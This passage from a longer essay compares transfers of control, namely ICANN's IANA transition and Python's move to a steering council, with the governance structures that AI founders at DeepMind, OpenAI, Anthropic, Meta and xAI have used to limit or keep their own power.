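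Jon Postel had picked ICANN's first board himself, "somewhat secretly, somewhat arbitrarily", according to Milton Mueller, a Georgia Tech professor who took part in the debates over internet governance (interviewed in Hendrix, 2025, *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us*). The Commerce Department approved ICANN but asked it to create a membership that would help elect the board. In 2000 internet users elected some directors, including Andy Müller-Maguhn of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' group. Mueller says the rest of the board shut the critics out of its decisions. ICANN then abolished the elections, as its rules allowed, and offered comment periods and working groups instead.

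The government had meant its role to be temporary, but it now had a reason to stay, since few people trusted ICANN to govern itself. It kept ICANN under contract to do IANA's work and approved every change to the root zone before Verisign, which had bought Network Solutions, published it. Other governments objected that the United States had created a supposedly independent body and then put itself in charge of it.

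### The conditions of March 2014

Two events increased the pressure on the United States to give up its special role. In December 2012, many governments attacked that role at a conference of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. The next year Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed how widely the National Security Agency spied on internet traffic. The surveillance made American control of any part of the internet harder to defend, even though it had nothing to do with ICANN.

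On March 14, 2014, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the Commerce Department that held the contract, announced that it intended to hand over its role. NTIA asked ICANN to organize a proposal that had broad support and met four principles:

- support the "multistakeholder" model, in which companies, engineers, users and governments all take part
- keep the domain name system secure and stable
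- meet the needs of those who use IANA's services
- keep the internet open

It also ruled out any plan that would replace it with a government or an intergovernmental organization. The existing arrangement would continue until it accepted a plan.

Like the Baruch Plan, this offer was conditional, but the recipients could meet its conditions by designing a better institution, without giving up anything of their own.

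Many people who worked with ICANN liked the idea of a transfer but worried about what ICANN would do without supervision. CircleID's *US Gov Announces Intent to Transition DNS Functions* (2014) reported Mueller's immediate warning that "countervailing forces" would have to keep it in check. At a meeting in London that June, the groups that make policy for domains such as .com issued their first joint statement, demanding a way to hold ICANN's board accountable once NTIA's oversight ended.

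### Building a body that could overrule the board

Drazek, Carter and colleagues (2022), who took part in the work that followed, describe it in *ICANN's Accountability and Transparency*. A working group tested the proposed rules against 38 imagined crises, called "stress tests", such as insolvency or capture by a government. In one, ICANN cancelled a 2009 agreement with the US government that required regular outside reviews. Nothing would have stopped ICANN from doing this, so the group had the reviews written into its bylaws.

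The main invention was the Empowered Community, made up of five groups that represent regional internet address registries, managers of country domains, organizations concerned with generic domains such as .com, individual users, and governments. Its nine powers include rejecting ICANN's budget, removing individual directors, recalling the whole board, and blocking changes to the fundamental bylaws. California law makes these powers enforceable in court, so the board can't abolish them as it abolished the elections. The US government shares one of the five groups with more than 170 other governments.

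Verisign and ICANN also had to remove NTIA's approval step from the system for updating the root zone. For 90 days they ran a new system without that step alongside the old one and checked that both produced identical root zone files.

All this took a year longer than planned, and NTIA extended the contract to September 30, 2016, which gave opponents in Congress more time to fight the change. For the 2015 and 2016 budget years, Congress barred NTIA from spending money on giving up its role. Senator Ted Cruz argued that the Obama administration was handing the internet to Russia and China, and that they would censor it. He failed to add another ban to a spending bill that September. On the contract's last day, a judge in Texas rejected a challenge by four state attorneys general, according to Managing IP's *Domain name system transitions to private sector*. The contract lapsed at midnight.

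In warning about censorship, Cruz misunderstood what the government controlled. The root zone lists top-level domains and does not affect what websites publish. China had been blocking sites on its own networks for years while the American contract was in force. The fear that governments might capture ICANN was more reasonable, and many of the stress tests dealt with it.

### What the United States kept

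The US government no longer has its contract with ICANN or approves changes to the root zone. But ICANN is still a California nonprofit, so American courts and officials have authority over it. In April 2020, California's attorney general urged ICANN to block the sale of the .org registry to a private equity firm for more than $1.1 billion, and two weeks later the board refused its consent. Many nonprofits that use .org welcomed the result, but no other country's officials had comparable standing to intervene. The Commerce Department has a separate agreement with Verisign that limits the price of .com names, and federal agencies run three of the thirteen root servers.

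In February 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine asked ICANN to remove .ru from the internet's root zone. ICANN declined in early March, saying it had to stay neutral.

It is less clear whether the Empowered Community can restrain the board. Drazek and colleagues reported in 2022 that nobody had yet needed to use any of its nine powers, and they credit careful design. But they helped with that design, and the powers would also go unused if they were too cumbersome. Attention has faded. CADE's *Review finds IANA numbering services met performance targets in 2025* reports that a public consultation in early 2026 drew no comments, and it notes one lapse, in a service that traces addresses back to names. CircleID's *ICANN Accountability Without gTLD Remedies Is Just Documentation* objects that applicants for new domains have won rulings against ICANN and still not received the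 domain they wanted.

### Van Rossum resigns

Python began as van Rossum's own project around 1990. Volunteers known as core developers eventually wrote most of it, but he had the final say over changes, under the joking title "benevolent dictator for life". Anyone who wanted to change the language wrote a Python Enhancement Proposal, or PEP, and he decided whether to accept it or chose someone to decide for him.

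In 2018 van Rossum backed PEP 572, which added a new way to assign a value in the middle of an expression. Developers argued about it in several enormous email threads and opposed it in two polls, according to Edge (2018), in *Python post-Guido*. Van Rossum accepted the proposal anyway. In a July 12 message to the core developers, quoted in Selivanov's reply, *Transfer of power* (2018), he wrote that he never again wanted to fight so hard and "find that so many people despise my decisions". He added, "I am not going to appoint a successor." He asked whether they would create a democracy, an anarchy, a dictatorship or a federation, and left them to decide how to judge proposals and admit new developers.

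Several developers hoped that van Rossum would at least choose among their plans for a new system of governance, which would have settled any doubt about its legitimacy. Three days later he replied, in *Transfer of power* (van Rossum, 2018), that he wanted to stay out of the decision. He was still president of the Python Software Foundation, the nonprofit behind the language, but he said the foundation should not decide either.

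### Seven proposals and a council

The developers wrote seven proposals, and 62 of the 94 eligible developers ranked them in a vote that ended in December 2018. One proposal won by beating each of the others in a head-to-head count, as the rules required. These are its results against four of the others, from *Python governance vote (December 2018)* (2018).

| Rival proposal | Who would decide | Winner's margin |
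|---|---|---|
| Community model | The developers, with no central authority | 40–22 |
| Trio | Three leaders | 37–20 |
| Technical leader | One person, much as before | 44–15 |
| External council | People from outside the core team | 55–6 |

After 28 years under one leader, Python's developers ranked a plan for another single leader sixth out of seven. They chose a five-member steering council, proposed in *PEP 8016* (Smith and Stufft, 2018). *PEP 8016* was a late entry and listed "Be boring" as its first goal. Smith and Stufft copied much of the text from the rules of Django, another open-source project, because they did not think Python was the place to experiment with governance.

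*PEP 13* (2018) contains Python's current governance rules. Core developers elect a new council after each main release of the language. The council can accept or reject any proposal, but it can't change its own rules. The core team can change those rules or dismiss the council with two-thirds of the votes cast.

No more than two of the council's five members may work for the same employer. Łukasz Langa, a core developer, had pointed out that a company could take over a three-member council by hiring two of its members. When all five vote, a majority is three, so two colleagues can't win alone. They could still outvote a single opponent if the other two members abstained.

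Van Rossum won the most votes in the first steering council election, with support from 45 of the 69 developers who voted (Smith and Durbin, 2019, *PEP 8100*). The other winners were also familiar names, and Edge (2019), in *Python elects a steering council*, concluded that the voters had largely stuck with the status quo. For most of 2019, Van Rossum had one of the council's five votes and a great deal of prestige. If he had stayed, the council might have become a committee that ratified his opinions. He withdrew from the second election that autumn, explaining in *Steering Council nomination* that the work felt "more like a chore to me than fun".

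In 2022 the council rejected a proposal that van Rossum had sponsored, PEP 677, which would have added a new notation for describing functions. The decision stood, and he remained a core developer.

### Why Python needed less preparation

For 16 years ICANN was not ready for the transfer, and the United States then spent two and a half years preparing it. Van Rossum made no preparations for handing over Python, which then had no settled way to approve changes to the language for about seven months.

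Python could function during the gap because existing programs kept running, and one developer suggested using the time to slow down and digest recent changes. The group that had to agree had fewer than a hundred members, all volunteers. Most had worked together for years, and the group already voted on whom to admit. The root zone can't go long without updates, because registries regularly need to replace the servers that answer queries for their domains. ICANN's community also included companies with money at stake and governments that distrusted each other.

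Van Rossum's refusal to design the new system probably made it more independent of him. Postel, by contrast, chose ICANN's first board, and people questioned the board's legitimacy for years. However, only core developers can vote for Python's council. In *An update on Python's governance*, Brett Cannon justified this rule for the original vote by saying the result would affect core developers most, but the rule leaves millions of Python users without a say. Elections also need candidates, and only six people stood for the five seats in late 2025, according to *Steering Council election* (2025).

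### Leaving or copying the system

People without a vote can still leave. The day after van Rossum resigned, a user asked on a mailing list whether projects should start moving to other languages. Angelico (2018) replied in *Guido van Rossum resigns as Python leader* that the core developers were now in charge, and that anyone who didn't trust them "should have jumped ship ages ago".

Python's license also lets anyone copy the language and develop it separately, which programmers call forking. A fork can force whoever controls a project to share that control. In late 2014, developers unhappy with how the company Joyent ran Node.js, a popular system for running JavaScript, launched a copy called io.js, and much of the active work moved there. Within a year the two projects had merged under a new foundation. A fork of Python would start with all of the code, but it would need its own developers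 and could not use the name, which belongs to the Python Software Foundation.

Copying the root zone is even easier, since it is a public file, but a separate copy is of little use unless almost everyone adopts it. If two rival roots each created a domain called .shop and gave it to different companies, the same web address could take two customers to two different stores. Ordinary users gain nothing by switching alone, but root server operators can switch together, as several did at Postel's request in 1998. A large country can also order its networks to use a national copy, and Russia passed a law in 2019 to prepare for that.

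Other countries' ability to copy the domain name system's root weakened American control over it long before 2016. If the US government had deleted a hostile country's domain, other countries would have had good reason to set up their own root, and the United States would have lost the control it was trying to use.

### Whether they had much to lose

A skeptic can therefore argue that neither the United States nor Van Rossum gave up much. Best Bits, a coalition of civil society groups, described the American role as not particularly "hands-on" even while welcoming its end. Van Rossum's pay did not depend on his title, and the job was making him miserable.

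For the United States, the record supports most of this argument. The government had real influence in 2005, when the Commerce Department received thousands of complaints about .xxx, a domain for pornography, and asked ICANN to delay it. ICANN later rejected the domain. When ICANN reversed that decision in 2011, the government criticized the move but still let the domain into the root. It could hardly use its veto, and keeping it gave other governments an argument for putting the internet under the United Nations. But Cruz and his allies valued the power enough to fight for it in Congress, and no later president can simply take it back.

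Van Rossum gave up more power than the skeptic acknowledges. Large companies depended on Python, and he could still get his way, having just pushed through a change that most respondents in two polls opposed. But that power had become unpleasant to hold, and he kept the affection and technical standing that won him the first election.

Because the stakes were low, both cases are poor guides to what someone would do if a fortune or a military advantage were at risk. The low stakes also help explain why both transfers lasted, since neither holder had much to gain by reversing them.

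## Legal limits AI founders have placed on their own control

When the founders of the leading AI companies drew up rules to limit their own power, they had far more to lose than van Rossum did. DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for an independent structure and never got one. OpenAI's founders put a nonprofit board in charge, but when the board fired the chief executive in 2023, he returned within days. Anthropic's founders gave a trust the right to choose most of the company's directors, then acquired a majority of the shareholders' votes when the company went public in November 2026.

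### DeepMind's talks with Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, an AI laboratory, in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. According to *Book review*, an essay on Sebastian Mallaby's book about Hassabis, the laboratory had gradually run short of money. Hassabis was unenthusiastic about joining Google, but he disliked the time and effort that fundraising took.

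DeepMind's founders got Google to promise not to use their technology for military purposes and to set up an ethics board. Google never named the board's members, and the board reportedly met only once, in 2015.

That year Google reorganized itself under a parent company, Alphabet, and DeepMind's founders began to ask for more independence. By 2017 they were telling staff that DeepMind would become a "global interest company". They considered making it a company limited by guarantee, a form many British charities use. Such a company has no shareholders, and its members promise to pay a small sum if it fails. The founders thought no single corporation should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build.

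The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Hassabis had told staff the talks were over. A group of mostly senior Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work instead.

DeepMind's founders had little to bargain with, because they had already sold the company. Google had held the residual rights since 2014, so the plan required Google, not the founders, to give up control. DeepMind also depended on Google's money and computers. It lost about £477 million in 2019, and Alphabet wrote off about £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed. The founders could have resigned, but they would have needed another backer willing to bear losses on that scale. In 2014 they could still have refused to sell, but they left the details of the ethics board until later, whereas Halban and Kowarski settled the terms for their nuclear patents in advance.

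Google's other limits on the use of AI did not last either. In February 2025 it dropped its 2018 public pledge not to build AI for weapons. In 2026 it agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for almost any purpose. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who had tried to prevent the agreement, resigned.

Hassabis nevertheless gained influence inside Google. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory and put him in charge of the combined laboratory. He now has more practical authority over AI than he had when he owned part of a small company, but Google can still overrule him.

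### The 2017 dispute at OpenAI

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015, partly because they feared what Google might do with DeepMind. A nonprofit has no owners, so nobody could buy control of it. But by the summer of 2017 the founders thought they would need billions of dollars for computers, and they discussed creating a for-profit company.

OpenAI's founders could not agree on who would control it. Emails from the time, which OpenAI published during Elon Musk's lawsuit against it, show that Musk wanted to be chief executive and to have initial control, which he said would "change quickly" as the board grew. Ilya Sutskever, who led the research, replied that the plan gave Musk "a path where you end up with unilateral absolute control over the AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most kinds of work.) In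 the same email, Sutskever asked Sam Altman why he cared so much about the title of chief executive.

OpenAI chose which emails to publish, so the emails may not present Musk's side fairly. But they show why his colleagues could not rely on his promise. Musk was offering to give up control later, when it would be worth more, and until then he would have had the power to change his mind.

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. The next year, its remaining leaders created a for-profit subsidiary, in which Altman took no shares, and put it under the nonprofit's board. They capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, with anything above that going to the nonprofit.

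In 2024 Musk sued, arguing that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charitable purpose for which he had given tens of millions of dollars. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, found that he had waited too long to sue, and the judge accepted its finding. The case therefore did not settle whether the founders had been bound to keep OpenAI a nonprofit.

### The board that fired Altman

OpenAI's board had unusual formal power. Its members did not answer to shareholders, and most had no financial stake in the company. On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

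After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, almost all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and offered to hire them. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

Nobody disputed the board's right to dismiss Altman. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the directors had formal authority over the company, but he had much of the real authority, because employees and investors wanted to work with him. Employees were also about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale might have collapsed without Altman. The directors weakened their position by explaining very little about their decision, so employees had no evidence to weigh against their loyalty to him.

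To keep Altman out, the board would have had to accept losing most of the staff. One director, Helen Toner, reportedly told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Her fellow directors were less willing to accept that outcome. Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman, signed the employees' letter demanding his return.

Altman made concessions to return. He stayed off the board until March 2024 and accepted an independent review, which found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, had prompted his dismissal. Employees might react differently if a board blocked a particular model's release and showed them evidence that it was dangerous. But replacing the chief executive is one of the clearest powers a board has, and when OpenAI's directors used it, their decision lasted less than a week.

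### OpenAI's agreement with California

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that its nonprofit would no longer control. It dropped the plan to end nonprofit control after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who can go to court to protect charitable assets. The restructuring that followed in October 2025 kept a limit on the power of OpenAI's leaders that they had tried to remove, so it was not purely voluntary.

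The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the equity in the new company, OpenAI Group. It also holds special shares that let it appoint and remove all of the company's directors. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that this protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants.

However, the foundation makes money when the company does. Suppose OpenAI is worth $500 billion and delaying a model for safety reasons would reduce that by 5 percent. The foundation would lose $6.5 billion that it could have spent on medical research or other good causes. Many of its directors also sit on the company's board, and Bret Taylor chairs both. Aprill said of these directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Among Danish foundation-owned companies, those whose boards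 overlapped heavily with their foundation's tended to have weaker results.

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee is the part that deals most directly with dangerous models. Altman was a member when OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling advanced AI, had just left the company, and Leike had accused it of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. Altman gave up his seat that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became the chair.

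A memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025 confirms the committee's right to halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. It also requires safety decisions to come before financial considerations. Kolter sits only on the foundation's board, but he can attend the company's board meetings and see the information it receives about AI safety. He told Fortune (2025) that the agreement largely confirmed powers his committee already had. But OpenAI's leaders can no longer quietly withdraw those powers, because they have promised California to keep them in place, and the state can sue.

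Under OpenAI's rules, an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, then Altman or someone he designates decides whether to release it. The committee does not approve each model in advance, so to stop a release it has to learn of the danger in time and be willing to overrule him. OpenAI publishes little about these decisions, so outsiders can't easily tell how closely the committee examines them.

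In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and the safety committee. He had led OpenAI's alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, and later evaluated advanced models for the US government. The foundation calls him "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate". Like Kolter, he can attend the company's board meetings but cannot vote. He remains a government adviser, but in that role he will not take part in matters involving OpenAI or evaluate any model.

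These appointments reduce the information problem that Aghion and Tirole described, since Kolter and Christiano can judge technical claims for themselves. But in 2025 the committee's other members also sat on the company's board, and a right to halt a release is most useful to a committee that can assess the release without relying on the company.

### Anthropic's trust as its founders designed it

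Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In 2023, before Altman's dismissal, they announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a purpose trust that shares the company's aim of developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. It would have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. Christiano was one of the first. The trust could choose only a minority of the directors at the start, but it would choose a majority within four years.

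The founders helped choose the first trustees. Since then, the trustees have chosen their own successors. Trustees serve one-year terms and can be reappointed any number of times.

Critics soon objected that Anthropic's stockholders might be able to take away the trust's power. The 2023 design included what Anthropic called "failsafe" provisions, which let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power, but Anthropic did not publish the figures. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that Anthropic had not publicly shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

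Anthropic included the provisions because the structure was untested and trustees who made serious mistakes would otherwise have been almost impossible to remove. Zeiss had the opposite problem with Abbe's rigid statute. But letting investors dissolve a trust fits poorly with the trust's purpose of resisting them, and outsiders could not judge how serious the danger was without seeing the agreement.

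The trust was slow to use its power. In April 2026 it filled its fourth seat on the seven-member board by appointing Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. In May Jay Kreps, another of its directors, resigned, and his seat was still empty in late October. During those months the trust had chosen only three of the six sitting directors, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, would have had the deciding vote in an even split. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie on the board.

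### Five classes of shares

Anthropic went public in November 2026 and sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, according to Anthropic (2026). Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock that separate votes from profits more completely than ordinary dual-class shares do.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
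| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Choosing a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

The general vote covers most matters that come before shareholders, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. The founders' single share always carries 50.1 percent of that vote, however much stock the company issues. The founders would keep this majority even if all seven sold every ordinary share they own to the public, which typical super-voting shares would not allow.

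If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote the share, its votes split in the same proportion as the Class A shareholders' votes. For example, if Class A holders vote 60 to 40 for a proposal while the founders are deadlocked, the founders' votes also split 60 to 40, and the proposal passes. This prevents one founder from blocking a decision by refusing to agree.

As founders leave, fewer of them are needed to control the share. Four of the seven make a majority now, but if only three remained, two could decide every general vote. The share ends once there have been fewer than three founders for 90 days, and Class A shareholders would then elect the three directors. The trust's own share has no end date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic until enough of them have left, after which the trust will run it.

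Before the listing, the founders had no extra votes. Common shareholders elected two directors (the Amodeis), and investors with preferred shares elected one. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August 2026 that the company planned to give its leaders extra voting power for the first time. The new share gave the founders the deciding vote on these three seats, including the one investors had filled, and left unchanged the trust's formal right to choose the other four directors.

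### Who can overrule the trust

The trust's share lets it elect and remove most of the board. But Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reports that the trust can't appoint or remove one of its four directors without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), the committee can refuse the trust's choice and put the question to a vote of employees. It can do the same if the trust tries to remove this director without alleging misconduct.

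This explains why some accounts say the trust chooses four directors and others say three. The difference would matter most in a crisis. Suppose the trustees decide that Dario Amodei should no longer run Anthropic. They can replace three directors with people who agree, but the board has seven members, so they need a fourth vote. The founders' three directors will presumably support him. If the remaining director does too, the trustees have to persuade either the nominating committee or the employees to let them make a change.

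Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the trust, as Mowshowitz notes, and OpenAI's experience in 2023 suggests how an employee vote might go. OpenAI's staff took the chief executive's side against a board that had explained itself badly, and many stood to lose money if he left. Anthropic's employees also own stock. They may care a great deal about the company's mission, and some probably joined because of it, but they work for the founders and rarely meet the trustees.

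Abolishing the trust would be harder than outvoting it on one seat. Before the listing, the company's charter gave other shareholders no way to override the trust. They could turn its special share into an ordinary one only with the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of stock. Changing the structure adopted at the listing also requires several groups to agree, according to Stokel-Walker.

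The arrangement also depends on two agreements outside the charter that were still private in early October 2026: the one that governs the trust, and a voting agreement that might affect how the trust picks directors. loops presumed that the trust agreement allowed some large majority of shareholders to dissolve the trust, as the failsafe provisions of 2023 did, and urged Anthropic to publish the agreement. If such a provision survived the listing and counted the founders' share, the founders would begin with 50.1 percent of the votes. The rule for changing the trust may therefore matter more than the number of directors the trust appoints.

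The trust also can't decide how Anthropic trains or releases a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, under the registration statement, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. The trust can advise the company and replace directors. Under the earlier charter, Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly left decisions about releasing dangerous models to the board.

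OpenAI's safety committee can stop a release directly, a right Anthropic's trust lacks. But the OpenAI Foundation owns a quarter of the business it supervises, while Anthropic's trustees gain nothing from Anthropic's success.

The two bodies also differ in what their members know. In late October 2026 the trust's four members were its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a health charity; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Mowshowitz calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its members are well qualified to notice a conflict of interest or a reckless strategy, but they would have more trouble disputing a technical claim that a model was safe. To judge such a claim, they would have to rely on the company or hire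 their own experts.

### The promise to give away 80 percent

Each of Anthropic's seven founders has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, according to Lichtenberg, worth almost $20 billion at the offering price. If all of them keep the pledge, they will give away about $112 billion in shares, and their combined stake will fall from roughly a tenth of the company to about 2 percent.

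Anthropic's founders will still have 50.1 percent of the general vote. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98 percent of their shares and keep a say in how the special share votes. Zuckerberg sought similar freedom when Facebook was already public, but had to drop the plan. Anthropic's founders set their terms before the public could buy any shares, so investors who disliked them could stay away.

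A founder who donates shares may still vote them. Dario Amodei votes the Anthropic shares of two charities, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

The pledge is a large sacrifice of wealth, but it transfers no control over AI to anyone. It may still affect how the founders use their control. A founder who will keep only a fifth of her gains has less reason to take a risk with a dangerous model to raise the share price. But she also loses less if the company makes bad decisions, which is the danger critics of dual-class stock warn about. And if she wants to do good with the money, she may want the shares to be worth as much as possible before she gives them away.

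### Meta and SpaceXAI

Mark Zuckerberg has fewer limits on his power at Meta. He holds about 13 percent of the equity but a majority of the votes, so he elects the whole board, and no trust or foundation can appoint a director. Outside shareholders have repeatedly voted by large majorities to give every share one vote, but his votes have defeated the proposal each time.

Meta's 2016 plan to issue non-voting shares would have ended Zuckerberg's extra votes if he left the company's leadership. Because Meta dropped the plan, he could retire and still choose the directors who oversee Meta's AI.

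Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation, but by May 2024 it had given up that status without announcing it. No outside body had to agree, and xAI remained a private company, so few people noticed for more than a year. In 2017 Musk had assured OpenAI's other founders that his control of their company would be temporary, but he has kept control of xAI. The company, now called SpaceXAI, has belonged to SpaceX since February 2026, and Musk controls it through his majority of SpaceX's votes.

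### Whether founder control protects a mission

Supporters of Anthropic's founders argue that without the founders' share, investors would gain power over the company because it needs so much money. Anthropic raised nearly $120 billion from its public offering and an accompanying private sale, and it has committed to spending about $900 billion over many years, almost all of it on computing. If shareholders could replace the directors the trust does not choose, they might pick people who would put growth ahead of caution. According to The Information, the founders' share was meant to shield them from this kind of pressure.

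Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, uses Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022 to show how an ordinary company can lose control of its purpose. Even if Twitter's directors thought him the wrong person to own a forum for public debate, their duty to shareholders required them to sell, because he offered far more than their advisers said the company was worth. Directors of a public benefit corporation could also have considered the public's interests.

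That legal status lets directors resist investors but barely requires them to. Delaware law lets shareholders sue if directors fail to balance profit against the public benefit, and owning $2 million of stock in a listed company is enough to bring a suit. At the offering price, that is about 24,100 Anthropic shares. But people harmed by an AI system can't sue on this ground unless they also own stock, and courts will accept almost any decision directors make in good faith if they are informed and have no conflict of interest. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

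Investors can also apply pressure without votes. Google, Amazon and other business partners hold non-voting stock in Anthropic, but some of them have contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw on promised financing or what happens if it misses a payment. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, cautions that there is no evidence that a supplier has used such rights to pressure the company. The special share protects the founders from being replaced, but even a founder with every vote would have to take these rights seriously because the company could still run out of money.

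Critics object that the founders themselves may be the danger. They face the same competition as everyone else, and Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own AI research. A founder who believes a worse company would otherwise win can justify almost any risk as part of the mission. *What could be more topical on the EAF* argues that competition and fundraising already drive Anthropic's decisions more than its formal safety procedures, and that its trust and board are weak and open to investors' influence. Protecting the founders from shareholders does not address this problem, because the founders hold the votes and are under this pressure themselves.

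The founders' defenders can reply that Anthropic has a check Meta and SpaceXAI lack. If the trust fills all its seats with independent people and the founders respect its choices, trustees with no financial stake will have chosen a majority of the directors. Frazier calls the structure "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen", but also describes the choice of trustees as "a gamble of sorts" on their character. The defenders' argument is strongest in the case of a hostile takeover or an investor campaign for quicker profits, when the founders and the trust would probably agree. It is much weaker if they disagree, because the founders wrote the rules so that the trust needs help from the nominating committee or the employees to win.

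A fixed end date, as Bebchuk and Kastiel propose, would have answered part of the objection without immediately exposing Anthropic to investors. Instead, Anthropic's founder share ends only when the founders leave, and they are young enough to keep it for decades.

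## What AI executives have offered to share, and on what conditions

AI executives have promised more in speeches and essays than their companies' legal documents require. Since 2016 they have offered the public a say in decisions, access to AI, a share of the gains, outside inspection and slower development. Most of these offers do not transfer control, though executives often describe all of them as sharing power.

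| Offer | Example | Who would gain control |
|---|---|---|
| A say in decisions | A board elected by the public | The voters, if the board can overrule the company |
| Access | Cheap or free use of a model | Users, but only over their own use |
| A share of the gains | Payments to every citizen | Nobody, unless people receive voting shares |
| Outside inspection | Evaluators working inside the company | Nobody, though other promises become easier to check |
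| A slower pace | A limit on how capable models may become | Whoever can enforce the limit |

All of these offers are about which people should hold control, but a company that lets AI systems make its most important decisions may leave no person in control.

### Access and money

Sam Altman often presents access to AI as a way of sharing power. In April 2026, Altman wrote in *Our principles* that either a few companies would control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, or people would hold power in a decentralized way. He preferred the second, and said OpenAI's goal was to get general AI to as many people as possible. In August, he said he worried that a handful of companies might end up in control, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026).

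ChatGPT users decide what to ask the model, but OpenAI decides what it refuses to do, what it costs and when to replace it. Mark Zuckerberg gave users more control when Meta released Llama's weights, since they could change their copies, but he still decided whether to release later models.

Altman has also proposed sharing the gains. In a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, he suggested an annual tax on large American companies of 2.5 percent of their market value, payable in shares to a fund for all adult citizens. After 20 years, if nobody sold, the original shareholders would own about 60 percent of a company (0.975²⁰) and the public would own the rest. This could transfer some control to the public if the shares carried votes, though much less at a company like Anthropic, whose founders have a majority of the votes however many shares it issues. The tax would need approval from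 Congress, which has not passed it.

### Altman's promises from 2016 to April 2026

In October 2016 Altman told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning a way for "wide swaths of the world" to elect representatives to a new governance board. He did not say when this would happen or what the board would decide, and OpenAI never held an election. In 2017 he said OpenAI wanted to be accountable only to humanity as a whole. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* later quoted this remark to defend the nonprofit's control.

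OpenAI made a more specific promise in its 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

This is the only one of Altman's early promises that would have required OpenAI to give up its own work to a rival. But OpenAI would decide whether the rival shared its values and how close the rival was to succeeding, and no outsider could enforce the promise. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes Anthropic, which says it puts safety first, as winning the race by September 2026, but OpenAI continued to compete with it.

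It is unclear whether the promise still stands. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quoted the clause from OpenAI's website as a current commitment. In his April 2026 principles, Altman does not mention the charter or repeat the promise to stop competing. He says only that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further, and OpenAI could do this while still competing with those efforts.

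In May 2023 Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that people should decide the limits and goals of very powerful AI democratically, as The Decoder reported. OpenAI then offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in how to do this, but said the results would not be binding on the company.

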